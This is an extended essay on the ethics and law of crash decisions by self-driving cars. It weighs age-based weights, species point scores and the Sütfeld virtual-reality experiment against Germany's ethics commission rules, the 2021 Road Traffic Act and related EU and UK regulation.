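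The choice of discount rate can reverse a crash decision. In the example of the child and the four 80-year-olds, a discount of 2% a year makes the child's remaining life worth about 38 years and the adults' about 34 in total, so the car hits the adults. At 3%, the figures are about 29 and 33, so the car hits the child. Both rates are "a few percent", and it's hard to see how a manufacturer could defend either one to the family of anyone the car killed.

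Respondents also gave a 30-year-old driver 17% less weight than a pedestrian of the same age, and a 70-year-old driver 31% less. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson think that responsibility or vulnerability may explain this. The discount rate that fits the answers was also lowest for children, and they suggest that respondents may have given children extra weight for being less responsible and less able to protect themselves. Respondents with children at home gave a ten-year-old more weight than other respondents did.

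Age weights depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. An earlier study, which asked each person to make only one choice, found that people valued saving one 30-year-old as much as saving 41 people aged 70. In the Swedish road survey, the equivalent number was about two. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that people asked a single question express a general belief that the young should come first, whereas a series of choices makes them weigh the trade-offs. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to distrust large age weights from one-question surveys.

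Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson's weights are for road projects, such as a footbridge near a school, that lower the risk for people nobody can yet identify. Respondents who would build the footbridge might still object to a car that steers towards a particular pensioner. The two researchers did not propose that governments should necessarily apply the weights.

### The charge of age discrimination

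Lin thinks both choices in the girl and grandmother example are wrong. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, commits its members not to discriminate by age. Age can matter when a director casts a child's part in a film, but Lin doesn't think it matters in a crash. A reason to prefer the girl does not make the preference legitimate, since people can also invent reasons to prefer one race or religion. Some official rules on automated driving also forbid weighting by age.

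The usual reply is that age differs from race and sex because everyone passes through every age. *Systemising triage*, a review of guidelines for rationing treatment during the Covid-19 pandemic, reports the argument that people who are old now were once young enough to have had priority. A rule that favours children for their first 18 years could therefore treat everyone equally over a whole life, which no rule that favours one race could do.

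The reply works well for people born after the rule begins, but less well for people who are already old by then. They would face the added risk under the rule without having had its protection as children, because there were no self-driving cars when they were young. The unfairness would fade over several decades, but the people it affects would be the first at risk.

*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* offers a different defence, based on the age at which people will die without help rather than their present age. On this view, a person who dies at 40 has had less life than one who dies at 70, and so has a greater need for more. The paper quotes a comparison that extending old lives instead of young ones is "like giving money to the rich". In medicine, present age and age at death can be decades apart, and two patients of the same age may die at different ages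 because they have different illnesses. For someone a car is about to kill, the two ages are the same, so a crash-decision rule would in practice still sort people by present age.

The comparison with wealth also assumes that old people have had good lives. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, objects that their lives have varied widely, partly because of injustices of gender, race, class and disability. An 80-year-old who has lived with poverty and pain may have had less of what makes life worth living than a fortunate 50-year-old. Davies concludes that fairness does not justify giving old people low priority as a group. But people who die in childhood are always among the worst off, so there may be a limited case for giving children priority.

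That conclusion is the most useful one here because it separates giving children extra weight from ranking adults by age. A finite child weight favors children but treats all adults alike. The life-years rule also ranks adults by age, and the fairness argument for that is much weaker.

### Age weights in health and safety policy

Hospitals have more time to decide than a car does and usually know their patients' ages, yet few of the Covid-19 guidelines used fair innings. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society put younger patients first only when clinical priority was similar. The Canadian Medical Association made a related suggestion, and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee set out five age ranges to compare. Belgium's advisory committee on bioethics rejected fair innings, and so did the Spanish health ministry, which considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

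A car could use the Australian approach by treating age as a tie-break, favouring children when the expected harm on two paths is about equal. This would favour the girl in Lin's example without affecting case 2, where four adults are at risk. It would also remove the worst results of the strict rule, because no group of adults would die to spare a child a minor injury. The designers would have to decide what "about equal" means.

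Road-safety budgets mostly ignore age. Governments commonly use the value of a statistical life, a sum based on what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson noted in 2003 that most public decisions used the same value for every life saved. Letting the value vary with age would not reliably favour the young. Adler and colleagues show that it may rise or fall with age, partly because people with more to spend will pay more for safety. A 50-year-old on a good salary could therefore get a higher value than a 20-year-old with many more years to live.

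### Infants and teenagers

People who want to favour the young disagree about which ages should come first. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that how bad death is for someone depends on the future they lose and how closely their present mind is connected to that future. A newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of its present life, so the connection is weak. On this account, death is generally worse for a teenager or young adult than for a newborn, although the newborn loses more years.

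*The badness of death and priorities in health* describes a similar division among rival principles for health spending. The paper compares groups of a thousand people each, from 20-week fetuses to 70-year-olds, and assumes that everyone saved will live to 86. The "youngest first" principle favours fetuses, infants and five-year-olds, while a "modified" version favours people of 15 and 30. The fair-innings principle covers every group except the 70-year-olds.

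Suppose a car must hit either a pram with a newborn in it or a 15-year-old. By the US life table, the newborn has 79.0 years left and the teenager 64.6, so a car with a life-years rule hits the teenager. Weights based on McMahan's account would probably make it hit the newborn. An eight-year-old already has memories and plans, so the account makes much less difference to case 2. With a single weight for everyone under 18, the newborn and the teenager count the same, and the designers do not have to settle which death is worse.

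## A numerical value for each species

If every animal counts the same as a human, the car kills an adult to save two cats, while the humans-only count and the age weights give animals no value. Buchanan's species score gives animals some value but less than a human, with 20 points (or 10) for a human, four for a cat, two for a dog and one for a horse. Scoring species is easier to defend than these particular numbers.

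### Why an animal might deserve points

Most people think it is bad to run over a dog and much worse to kill a person. Counting only human casualties and using animals to break ties fits both beliefs, but exact ties are rare once a planner works with probabilities. If avoiding the dog is even slightly riskier for a person, the car runs over the dog.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, Leon Sütfeld, a cognitive scientist at the University of Osnabrück, objected to the rule that human well-being always comes first. He asked whether it would forbid a car to avoid a dog when doing so carries the slightest chance of a mild injury to someone. Human drivers who brake for a dog accept a small risk that the car behind will hit them. Giving each species a numerical value allows a self-driving car to accept such risks too, and the values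 determine how much risk to people it will accept.

Sütfeld and colleagues also point out that people already treat species very differently in other parts of life. They guess, reasonably, that the public might accept a car that favours pets over game or birds.

The other advantage of a score is that anyone can read it. A reader can see the ranking in Buchanan's table and ask for a reason, whereas a neural network trained on driving records might rank a horse below a cat without anyone noticing. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, add that a model with readable numbers is easy to correct, because a regulator can change one value or remove a factor that the law forbids. This advantage would shrink if owners could edit the table, because nobody else would know which numbers a given car was using. Buchanan wondered whether buyers might one day purchase ethical options for their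 cars.

### What the points decide

In case 1, the three cats total 12 points. The car hits them if a human has 20 points, as in one printing of the article, but it hits the adult if a human has 10, as in the other.

Case 2 has no animals, so the score gives the same result as the equal-count rule and the car hits the child. In case 3, the cats total 8 and the dogs 10, so the car hits the cats. Buchanan's remark that a big group of dogs would outrank two cats is true for five or more dogs, because four only tie with the cats.

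In Case 4, a 95% chance of killing a dog comes to 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. A 5% chance of killing the adult comes to 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, or half a point if a human has 10. The car therefore takes the path towards the adult even if a collision would be fatal. Taking that path may well be right if the adult risks only a bruise, and the score is meant to allow such trades. But few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of killing someone to save a dog. The car makes the same choice in both versions of the case because a human is worth too few points for even a fatal injury to change the result.

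The obvious fix is to raise the value of a human and leave the animals' values unchanged. The table below adds a version in which a human is worth 1,000 points. The last column gives the highest risk of killing a person that the car would accept to avoid a 95% chance of killing a dog.

| Points for a human | Cats that outweigh one person | Dogs | Horses | Accepted risk of killing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
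| 10 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19% |
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 501 | 1,001 | 0.19% |

Some people hold that no number of cats should outweigh a person, and even someone who accepts a finite number would hardly choose six. If a human is worth 1,000 points, outweighing one would take more animals than any real crash would involve. But the car would still accept a risk of roughly one in 500 of a person's death to save a dog, which many people would find too high. For the car to spare the adult in the fatal version of case 4, a human must be worth more than 38 points.

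A higher human value does not change the ranking of the animals. The car in case 3 hits the cats whether a human has 10 points or a million.

### The loose horse

In case 5, the loose horse ahead scores 1 and the cat to the side scores 4, so the car drives into the horse if the occupants don't count.

Hitting a horse is more dangerous for a car's occupants than hitting a cat. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula for the change of speed in a collision gives a rough idea of the difference. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary animal, a 500 kg horse changes the car's speed by about 12.5 km/h, and a 4 kg cat by about 0.1 km/h. The formula probably understates the danger from the horse, because a horse is tall enough for its body to come over the bonnet and through the windscreen.

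If the occupants count, their risk goes into the total for the path ahead. With one person in the car, and no danger to that person from hitting the cat, the horse's path becomes the worse one when

1 + (points for a human × chance of injury) > 4

which happens above a 15% chance of injury if a human has 20 points, and above 30% if a human has 10. With four people aboard, the thresholds fall to 3.75% and 7.5%.

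These figures follow Buchanan's list, in which every injury counts in full regardless of severity. Including severity makes the result worse for the occupants. If a broken leg has a severity of 0.2, a car with the 20-point score turns towards the cat only when a lone occupant's chance of breaking a leg exceeds 75%. With the 10-point score, the car never turns, because a broken leg adds only two points even when it is certain, so the car would kill the horse and break its passenger's leg rather than hit the cat.

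If the horse has a rider, the two together score 21 (or 11), so the car hits the cat instead. A dog on a lead is likewise safer than a stray, because hitting it would probably mean hitting its owner.

Road incidents involving horses are not unusual in Britain. The British Horse Society (2026), a charity that collects reports through an app, recorded 2,810 of them in 2025. They killed 59 horses and injured 82 horses and 86 people. West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Drivers asked to go wide and slow near horses* (2026) describes the 86 as riders. Over the ten years from 2016, the charity recorded the deaths of 559 horses and eight people, and injuries to 999 people. Two of the bodies that supply its figures cover Dartmoor and the New Forest, where ponies roam beside open roads, so some of the horses killed were probably loose, like the one in case 5.

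The charity's figures don't include the probability we need for case 5, which is the chance that a car's occupants are harmed when the car hits a horse. Dividing 86 by 2,810 gives 3%, but that is not the share of collisions with horses that injure someone, because most of the incidents are near misses. In 2025, 78% involved a driver passing too closely and 83% a vehicle passing too fast, and many involved both.

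The totals are also uncertain. *Equestrian road safety*, a review of fourteen studies, concludes that current statistics significantly underestimate the problem. The charity's earlier release, *Drivers passing unsafely still cause of equine related road incidents*, lists 47 people killed between November 2010 and 2024. If only eight died from 2016 onwards, at least 39 must have died in the five years before, which suggests that the charity changed how it counts. It is safer to conclude that incidents with horses injure people regularly. A score that gives hitting the horse the lowest penalty is therefore badly designed unless it also counts the people in the car and on the horse.

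### Why a cat before a dog, and a dog before a horse

Buchanan ranks smaller animals above larger ones without explaining why, so the animals that pose the most danger to a car rank lowest. Smaller animals' greater fragility can't explain the order, because the severity term already accounts for it.

One possible reason for valuing species differently comes from moral philosophy. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that animals count morally but that most count for less than people do. He holds that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities, such as the ability to plan and to care about one's future. In his view, the same harm matters less when it happens to a being with lower status.

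Kagan's view supports the general idea of a score better than Singer's does. Both accept that a person usually loses more by dying, but Kagan also gives the animal's loss less weight because of its lower status. Suppose, for illustration, that a person loses ten times as much as a cat by dying and has five times its status. The person's death would then be 50 times as bad as the cat's. Under Buchanan's score, it is five times as bad, or two and a half. The common formula gives every death a severity of 1, so the weight has to cover both the size of the loss and the status of the victim. This is another reason to think that the human value is too low.

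Kagan's view does not support the order of the animals. Cats, dogs and horses all feel pain, learn and form attachments, and cats have no obvious mental capacity that horses lack. The three would probably get similar scores on a view based on capacities.

One possible measure is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to complex thought. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) reports roughly 500 million in dogs and 250 million in cats. Humans have about 16 billion. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (Roth and Dicke, 2005) gives an older, cruder estimate of 1.2 billion for horses. On a scale where a human has 20 points, a horse would get about 1.5, a dog 0.6 and a cat 0.3, the reverse of Buchanan's order.

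Roth and Dicke's own figures give cats about 300 million neurons and dogs about 160 million, so the ranking of those two depends on the method. The horse comes first either way. But a neuron count is a poor measure of how much an animal suffers or how much its life is worth to it, and nobody should program a car with one. It is useful here only because it shows that a measurable alternative exists and gives a different order from the published one.

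Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires British drivers to stop and report a collision with a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog, but not with a cat or a wild animal. In its reply to the UK Parliament petition *Legislate to require drivers to report collisions with cats*, the government said the listed species have the status of working animals rather than pets. The petition had 189,192 signatures when it closed in June 2026. Its supporters describe cats as family members and want drivers to stop, check and report.

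In February 2026 the government replied that it had no plans to change the law. It said that cats are small and often active at dawn or dusk, so many drivers don't notice hitting one and prosecution would be difficult. In a written answer later that month, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2026), the government added that a new duty might make no difference to drivers who know they have hit a cat and don't report it. Parliament debated the petition on 26 October. In *My Week In Parliament*, the MP Arthur (2026) reports urging the government to review the law to give cat owners better protection. A petition debate cannot amend the Act, and the government had already said that a change would need primary legislation.

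The law covers horses and dogs but not cats, which is only weak evidence against Buchanan's values for the animals. A duty to report a crash afterwards does not tell a driver which animal to avoid. The official reason for the list also concerns the work that animals do for people, although a lapdog has the same protection as a sheepdog. The petition does show that many people care about cats as much as lawmakers seem to care about dogs. That might justify equal points for the two, but it doesn't explain why a cat should have double.

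A horse also commonly lives longer than a cat or a dog and usually costs far more to replace. It is hard to find a reason to rank the horse last. Buchanan most likely chose the numbers to illustrate how a score works, not as a considered ranking.

### Dogs, goats and people in virtual reality

If philosophy and biology don't supply the numbers, a designer might get them from people's choices. Sütfeld and colleagues tried this in a 2017 virtual-reality experiment with 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each participant wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. The car had no brake, and the screen went black just before the impact.

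The researchers used 17 obstacles, which were animals, people of different ages, groups, and objects such as hay bales. They sometimes left one lane empty to check for mistakes. Participants had four seconds to choose in some rounds and one second in others. After the team excluded four participants, 909 choices remained for each time limit.

The team then compared three statistical models. The first gave a separate number to each pair of obstacles, such as boy against woman. The second gave each obstacle a value, and the third gave each category a value: empty lane, object, animal, human or group. All three also allowed for preferences for one lane and for staying in the starting lane. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices that had not been used to fit it.

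| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct with four seconds | Correct with one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A model with one value per obstacle did slightly better than one with a separate number for every pair, so a simple scale describes these choices well, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable score. The accuracy is a little overstated, because three of the four excluded participants made choices that contradicted the model more than half the time. Many of the choices were also easy to predict, such as hitting a hay bale rather than a child.

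The third row matters most for Buchanan's table. Treating all animals as equal predicted people's choices about as well as giving each species its own value, so the experiment gives little support for fine distinctions between species. It doesn't rule them out either, because each of the 153 possible pairs came up only about six times at each speed, and the researchers expected a larger study to find real differences within the categories. The pair-by-pair model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No single scale could reproduce that circular ranking, but it may well be noise, given how few choices there were per pair.

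The dog had the highest value of any animal at both speeds. It was the only common pet in the experiment, so designers can't use the result to rank cats against dogs, though respondents in the much larger Moral Machine survey ranked cats lower. Sütfeld and colleagues used only one computer model of each obstacle and warn that its appearance may have affected the choices, so a different breed of dog might have scored differently.

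### Why the fitted values do not add up

It is tempting to take the values from such an experiment, put them into Buchanan's table and let the car add them. This would be a mistake, and the reason lies in how the model works. Leaving aside the lane preferences, it predicts a choice between two obstacles A and B as

probability of sparing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

For unhurried choices, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance that a participant spares the boy. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding the same amount to every value leaves the predictions unchanged.

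Sums behave differently. Take one boy against two men:

| Change to every value | Boy | Two men | One boy against one man | Adding the values spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 4.24 | Boy, 65.5% | The two men |
| Subtract 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Boy, 65.5% | The boy |

The two rows fit the experiment equally well but lead to opposite decisions about the group, so the choices between single obstacles don't determine what a car should do when faced with two men, five dogs or three cats.

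A defender of the method could fix the zero point by giving the empty lane a value of zero, since driving down it harms nobody. But the gap between two species' values would still measure how consistently people choose one over the other, rather than how much the two differ in worth. If every participant spared a dog over a goat, the gap would be very wide, even if each participant thought the dog only slightly more important.

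People made more mistakes when they had less time to choose. When one lane was empty and the other had an obstacle, they hit the obstacle 12% of the time with one second to choose, compared with 2.8% with four seconds. The spread of the fitted values also shrank by half, but this doesn't mean that lives differ less in value when a driver is in a hurry.

Converting the values into odds doesn't show how many men participants think a boy is worth. The boy's advantage over the man corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1, which means only that participants would spare the boy in about 19 choices out of 29.

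The experiment included some groups, but the model gave each group its own value, like any other obstacle, instead of calculating it from the group's members. Sütfeld and colleagues list how to treat groups among the questions they left open, along with how to account for different probabilities and severities of a collision. A score for real crashes needs all three. To get exchange rates between species, researchers would have to vary the numbers on each side, as Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson did with lives saved by road projects. They could ask how many goats people would sacrifice for one dog, or what risk of a broken arm they would accept to avoid killing the dog.

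### From what people do to what a car should do

Even a perfect set of exchange rates would describe only what people choose. In *Commentary* (2017), the philosopher Geoff Keeling criticises the Osnabrück approach on this point. He argues that how people allocate harm in a simulated crash doesn't show how a car ought to allocate it. Sütfeld and colleagues could respond that snap judgements determine what is right, but they would have to explain why, and Keeling doubts that they can. Drivers in a crash are under pressure and think badly, whereas a car's designers have time to reflect, so people can reasonably expect better decisions from them. Keeling would have the designers start instead from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which looks for principles that people could agree on.

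In their reply, Sütfeld and colleagues deny that they want cars to copy human behaviour without reflection. They treat the fitted values as starting points that higher-level rules can override. They also note that philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and that utilitarianism has awkward results too, such as hitting the cyclist who wears a helmet. They answer the charge of snap judgement by saying that participants given four seconds agreed with one another surprisingly closely, which doesn't look like a breakdown of critical thinking.

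Later evidence eases the concern about haste. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with plain text, and short time limits with unlimited time. The method had little influence on the choices overall. One of the two studies included a dog, a goat and a boar, but the main findings concern the age and sex of human victims, so they are less informative about animals. They do suggest that people with time to think in front of a screen choose much as they do when driving in virtual reality.

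Keeling's main objection still applies, because a considered preference is still only a preference. If the fitted values are a first draft, someone still has to decide what the final numbers should be, and on what grounds. Kagan's account or Singer's provides grounds for weighing humans against animals. Both provide little basis for weighing a cat against a dog, so a designer who wants to give the two different points would have to rely on the public's affection for one or the other.

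Sütfeld and colleagues also seem right to say that observation can draw attention to things that matter to people but that moral theories tend to neglect, such as the value of animals. That supports giving animals some points in a car's planner, perhaps the same number for a cat, a dog and a horse until someone has a reason to value them differently.

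## Human life first, with no distinction between persons

Germany's official rules put people first and don't allow a car to rank them by age, sex or health, so a car could use a species score only to choose between animals.

The rules began with an ethics commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 parliament turned the main rules on crashes into law.

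### The commission's rules for a crash

Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. Once a collision is unavoidable, the car must accept harm to an animal if that prevents injury to a person. In case 1 it hits the three cats, and in case 4 it heads towards the dog, although the dog will almost certainly die and the adult would probably have been unhurt. The commission accepted that animals can suffer and deserve protection, but it did not give them the same status as humans. When no person is at risk, protecting "highly developed" animals comes before preventing ordinary property damage.

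The commission did not rank animal species, so case 3 remains open. A manufacturer could count the cats and dogs equally or give each species a point value. In case 5, hitting the horse could injure the people in the car, so the car turns towards the cat.

The commission knew that rule 7 was a simplification, because damage to property can also hurt people, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power supply. The commission kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases, whereas no car could yet follow a more precise one.

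Rule 9 deals with choices between people. It strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" and lists age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, summed up the aim in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*: programmers should not decide who lives and who dies. The same rule makes three further points:

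- A car must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The third point protects the customers of the roadside café, whom a plain head count would sacrifice to save more people on the road. It is less clear who else counts as uninvolved. In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The children are on the road, but they did not create the danger posed by the car.

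The commission also held that nobody should have to sacrifice their life because they are using a car. It limited this principle with a duty not to sacrifice uninvolved people, so the car should apparently go over the cliff if the children are uninvolved. But it used the same example to question whether software should make such decisions at all, because a programmer has then made the choice to accept death for the occupant, which a human driver can make personally.

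In Rule 8, the commission concluded that nobody can program a choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find that the driver was not to blame. A programmer has to decide in advance for every similar case, without the particular facts that might excuse a driver. The commission wanted an independent public agency to study crashes and pass on the lessons.

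### Hijacked aircraft and human dignity

The ban on offsetting victims has a precedent in a case about aircraft. In January 2005 Germany authorised its armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The law followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in 2003, when an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed peacefully.

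Six people challenged the law on the ground that they often flew. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the judges declared it void. Some of their reasons concerned the limits on using the military inside Germany. The reasons that matter for cars came from the constitutional guarantees of life and human dignity:

1. Every human life has equal value, whatever the person's condition and however long they have left to live.
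2. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
3. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot affect what happens to them, and a state that shoots them down uses their deaths as a means of saving others.
4. No law may therefore authorise the state to kill them, even to protect people on the ground.

The judges also rejected the argument that passengers consent to this risk by boarding, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They rejected the argument that the passengers will die anyway, because a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one and officials on the ground could rarely be sure that nobody would survive. The state must protect the people below, but only by constitutional means. Shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they could stop the attack at any time.

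The reply about remaining life also applies to the life-years rule. If a passenger with minutes to live has full protection, so does an 80-year-old with nine years left. The judgment restricts the state rather than car manufacturers, but it would make it very hard for parliament to require cars to weight lives by the years remaining.

The comparison with shooting down a hijacked plane is weaker for a rule that only counts casualties. A fighter pilot would fire at particular people, whereas a car's designers choose a general rule before anyone knows whom it will harm. A skidding car may also be about to hit someone whatever it does. The hijacked passengers were in mortal danger too, but from the hijackers, and the state would have added its own attack by shooting down the plane.

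The judges did not decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order to shoot anyway. The commission takes a similar view of human drivers. A court may excuse an act afterwards even if no law or program may authorise it in advance.

### One person against several

The commission thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The program would then have been in everyone's interest, including the eventual victims', before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

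The reasoning resembles Gogoll and Müller's case for a common crash setting and the argument of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Nida-Rümelin also spoke to the commission about dilemmas.

Read strictly, "in equal measure" is a condition that almost no real safety measure would meet. Suppose the program lowers a bus commuter's yearly risk of dying on the road by 30% and a lone cycle courier's by 10%. Both are safer, but the program fails the condition because the commuter gains more. The comparison with vaccination suggests a looser reading, in which it is enough that everyone gains, because vaccines do not protect everyone equally either.

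The commission did not accept that a car may kill one person to save several others, and it classified killing or seriously injuring someone as wrong without exception. But it added that a different decision might be necessary when several people are already in immediate danger, and that it seemed reasonable then to choose the course in which the fewest people die. The members could not agree on this and asked for more research.

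Case 2 falls into this gap. If the four adults are in the road and the child is standing safely to one side, steering towards the child looks like the sacrifice the commission rejected. If the car is sliding and will hit either the child or the adults, all five are already in danger, and the commission leaned towards saving the four. The child's age makes no difference in either version.

Someone who defends both the ban on personal features and a head count can reply that counting people is different from ranking them. Counting requires no information about who the people are and gives each the same weight, as Parfit does in his answer to Taurek.

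But the 2006 judgment shows that valuing lives equally doesn't automatically permit adding them up. The passengers' lives were worth as much as those on the ground, and the judges still wouldn't let the state compare the number of lives on each side. German rules therefore need a separate reason to permit counting, and the best available is that the car's program lowers everyone's risk before the crash.

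### The 2021 act

The crash clauses appear in a new section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which covers cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. In translation, the system must:

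- a) aim to avoid and reduce harm;
- b) take account of the importance of different legally protected interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another of them, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
- c) provide for no further weighting by personal features when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

Parliament passed the bill on 20 May 2021. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) lists pages of amendments, none of which change these three clauses. In its explanatory notes, the government traces the clauses to the commission and to the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life. It gives the same examples of personal features as rule 9, and says the act does not settle particular dilemmas because any list of them would be incomplete.

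The act is narrower than the commission's rules in three ways. One is that clause (b) gives the highest priority to human life, while rule 7 protects people from any injury. If the adult in case 4 risks only a bruise, the car must steer towards the dog under rule 7, but the act allows it to spare the dog. This partly answers Sütfeld's objection to always putting human well-being first.

Clause (c) applies when lives are in danger, so its wording doesn't cover a choice between breaking a child's arm and breaking an adult's. The commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features covers both injuries and deaths. The gap in clause (c) may matter little in practice, because a planner can seldom rule out that a collision will be fatal.

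The act does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims. The number of people on a path is not a personal feature, so clause (c) neither requires nor forbids counting them. The constitution still limits what a manufacturer may program with the state's approval, but nobody knows exactly where that limit lies for cars.

### What a manufacturer must do

Manufacturers must carry out a risk assessment, describe the system and write an operating manual. They must also make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the technical requirements, including the crash clauses. If the requirements are met and the declaration is in order, the authority grants an operating permit. The car also needs approval for the area where it will drive.

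The commission would not hold a manufacturer liable for every death, and it compared crash software with airbags. When an airbag inflates incorrectly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk.

A 2022 ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, turns the act into more detailed requirements. A car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. It has no duty to swerve into someone else's path. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of others, it must not rank the others below the occupants. This rules out a car that always puts its occupants first, but a car that put them last would still comply.

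The ordinance also normally limits shuttles with standing or unbelted passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, because harder braking could throw people to the floor. Shuttles may have to exceed this limit in some situations, depending on the danger to passengers and to people outside. Engineers still have to decide how many minor passenger injuries are acceptable in a full emergency stop for one pedestrian.

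Outsiders cannot easily check whether a car follows the crash clauses. The owner must store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, including the car's position, speed and acceleration. The act's list of data does not include the score that the planner gave each path, so the record might show that a car turned left but not why. Tests before approval could reveal more, and the ordinance requires them to show that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles. The authority can exempt test vehicles from section 1e, which contains the crash clauses.

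### Approval outside Germany

The German government presented its act as a temporary measure until the European Union had common rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) now sets uniform procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer seeking EU approval for a vehicle type must show that its driving system meets the specifications. The current version dates from March 2026. According to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law, the changes in this version prepare for approving vehicles in unlimited numbers, starting with cars that park themselves at very low speed.

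Member states still decide where a vehicle with EU approval may drive. In February 2026 the German industry association Bitkom was still calling for a common EU permit for operation and operating areas, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It also complained that adding neighbouring streets to an approved area can amount to a new application.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted uniform rules for approving automated driving systems. The rules will become Regulation No. 185 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), cover cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

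Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Cars with quite different crash-decision rules could meet this standard of overall safety, so it does not by itself determine whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting several.

### The 2015 rules under German law

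German rules reject most of Buchanan's list, but the humans-only head count may survive:

| Rule | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-count, all animals | Forbidden, because animals could outweigh a person | Forbidden when a human life is at risk |
| Equal-count, humans only | Perhaps justifiable as general programming, with no agreement on one against several | Neither required nor forbidden |
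| Child-first | Forbidden | Forbidden when lives are in danger |
| Species score | Forbidden between people and animals, open between animals | Forbidden when enough animals could outweigh a human life, open between animals |

The finite child weight and the life-years rule fail for the same reason as the child-first rule. Using age only to break ties, as some hospitals' guidelines do, would also fail, because rule 9 has no exception for ties.

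### Ignoring age when bodies differ

A car that ignores age does not protect everyone equally if the same impact hurts some people more. Suppose a car must hit either a child or an adult, and the collision would have a severity of 0.5 for the child and 0.3 for the adult. A planner that is not allowed to consider age scores both the same and chooses at random, so the average harm is 0.4. A planner that took age into account would hit the adult, for a harm of 0.3. Ignoring age therefore increases the average harm, and children bear the increase.

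The commission could reply that it deliberately excluded physical differences, since its list of prohibited distinctions includes physical constitution. On this view, equal treatment limits the reasons a car may act on but doesn't guarantee equal injuries. Letting cars consider frailty would also direct crashes at strong and healthy people. Under such a rule, a car using the crash statistics that Goodall quotes would hit a 20-year-old driver to spare a 70-year-old.

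This is a good defence of the rule, but it gives up the claim that the rule is neutral in its effects. Designers can reduce the unfairness before a crash becomes unavoidable, because rule 9 covers only unavoidable accidents. Under the German ordinance, for example, cars must obey special speed requirements near schools. Driving slowly there protects children without choosing another victim.

Age is also hard to remove completely from the physics. The Munich planner's formula uses the mass of each party. If the planner estimated every pedestrian's mass, it would calculate that a 1,500 kg car changes a 25 kg child's speed about 4% more than an 80 kg adult's. A strict reading of rule 9 would require one standard mass for all pedestrians, which would make the estimate slightly less accurate.

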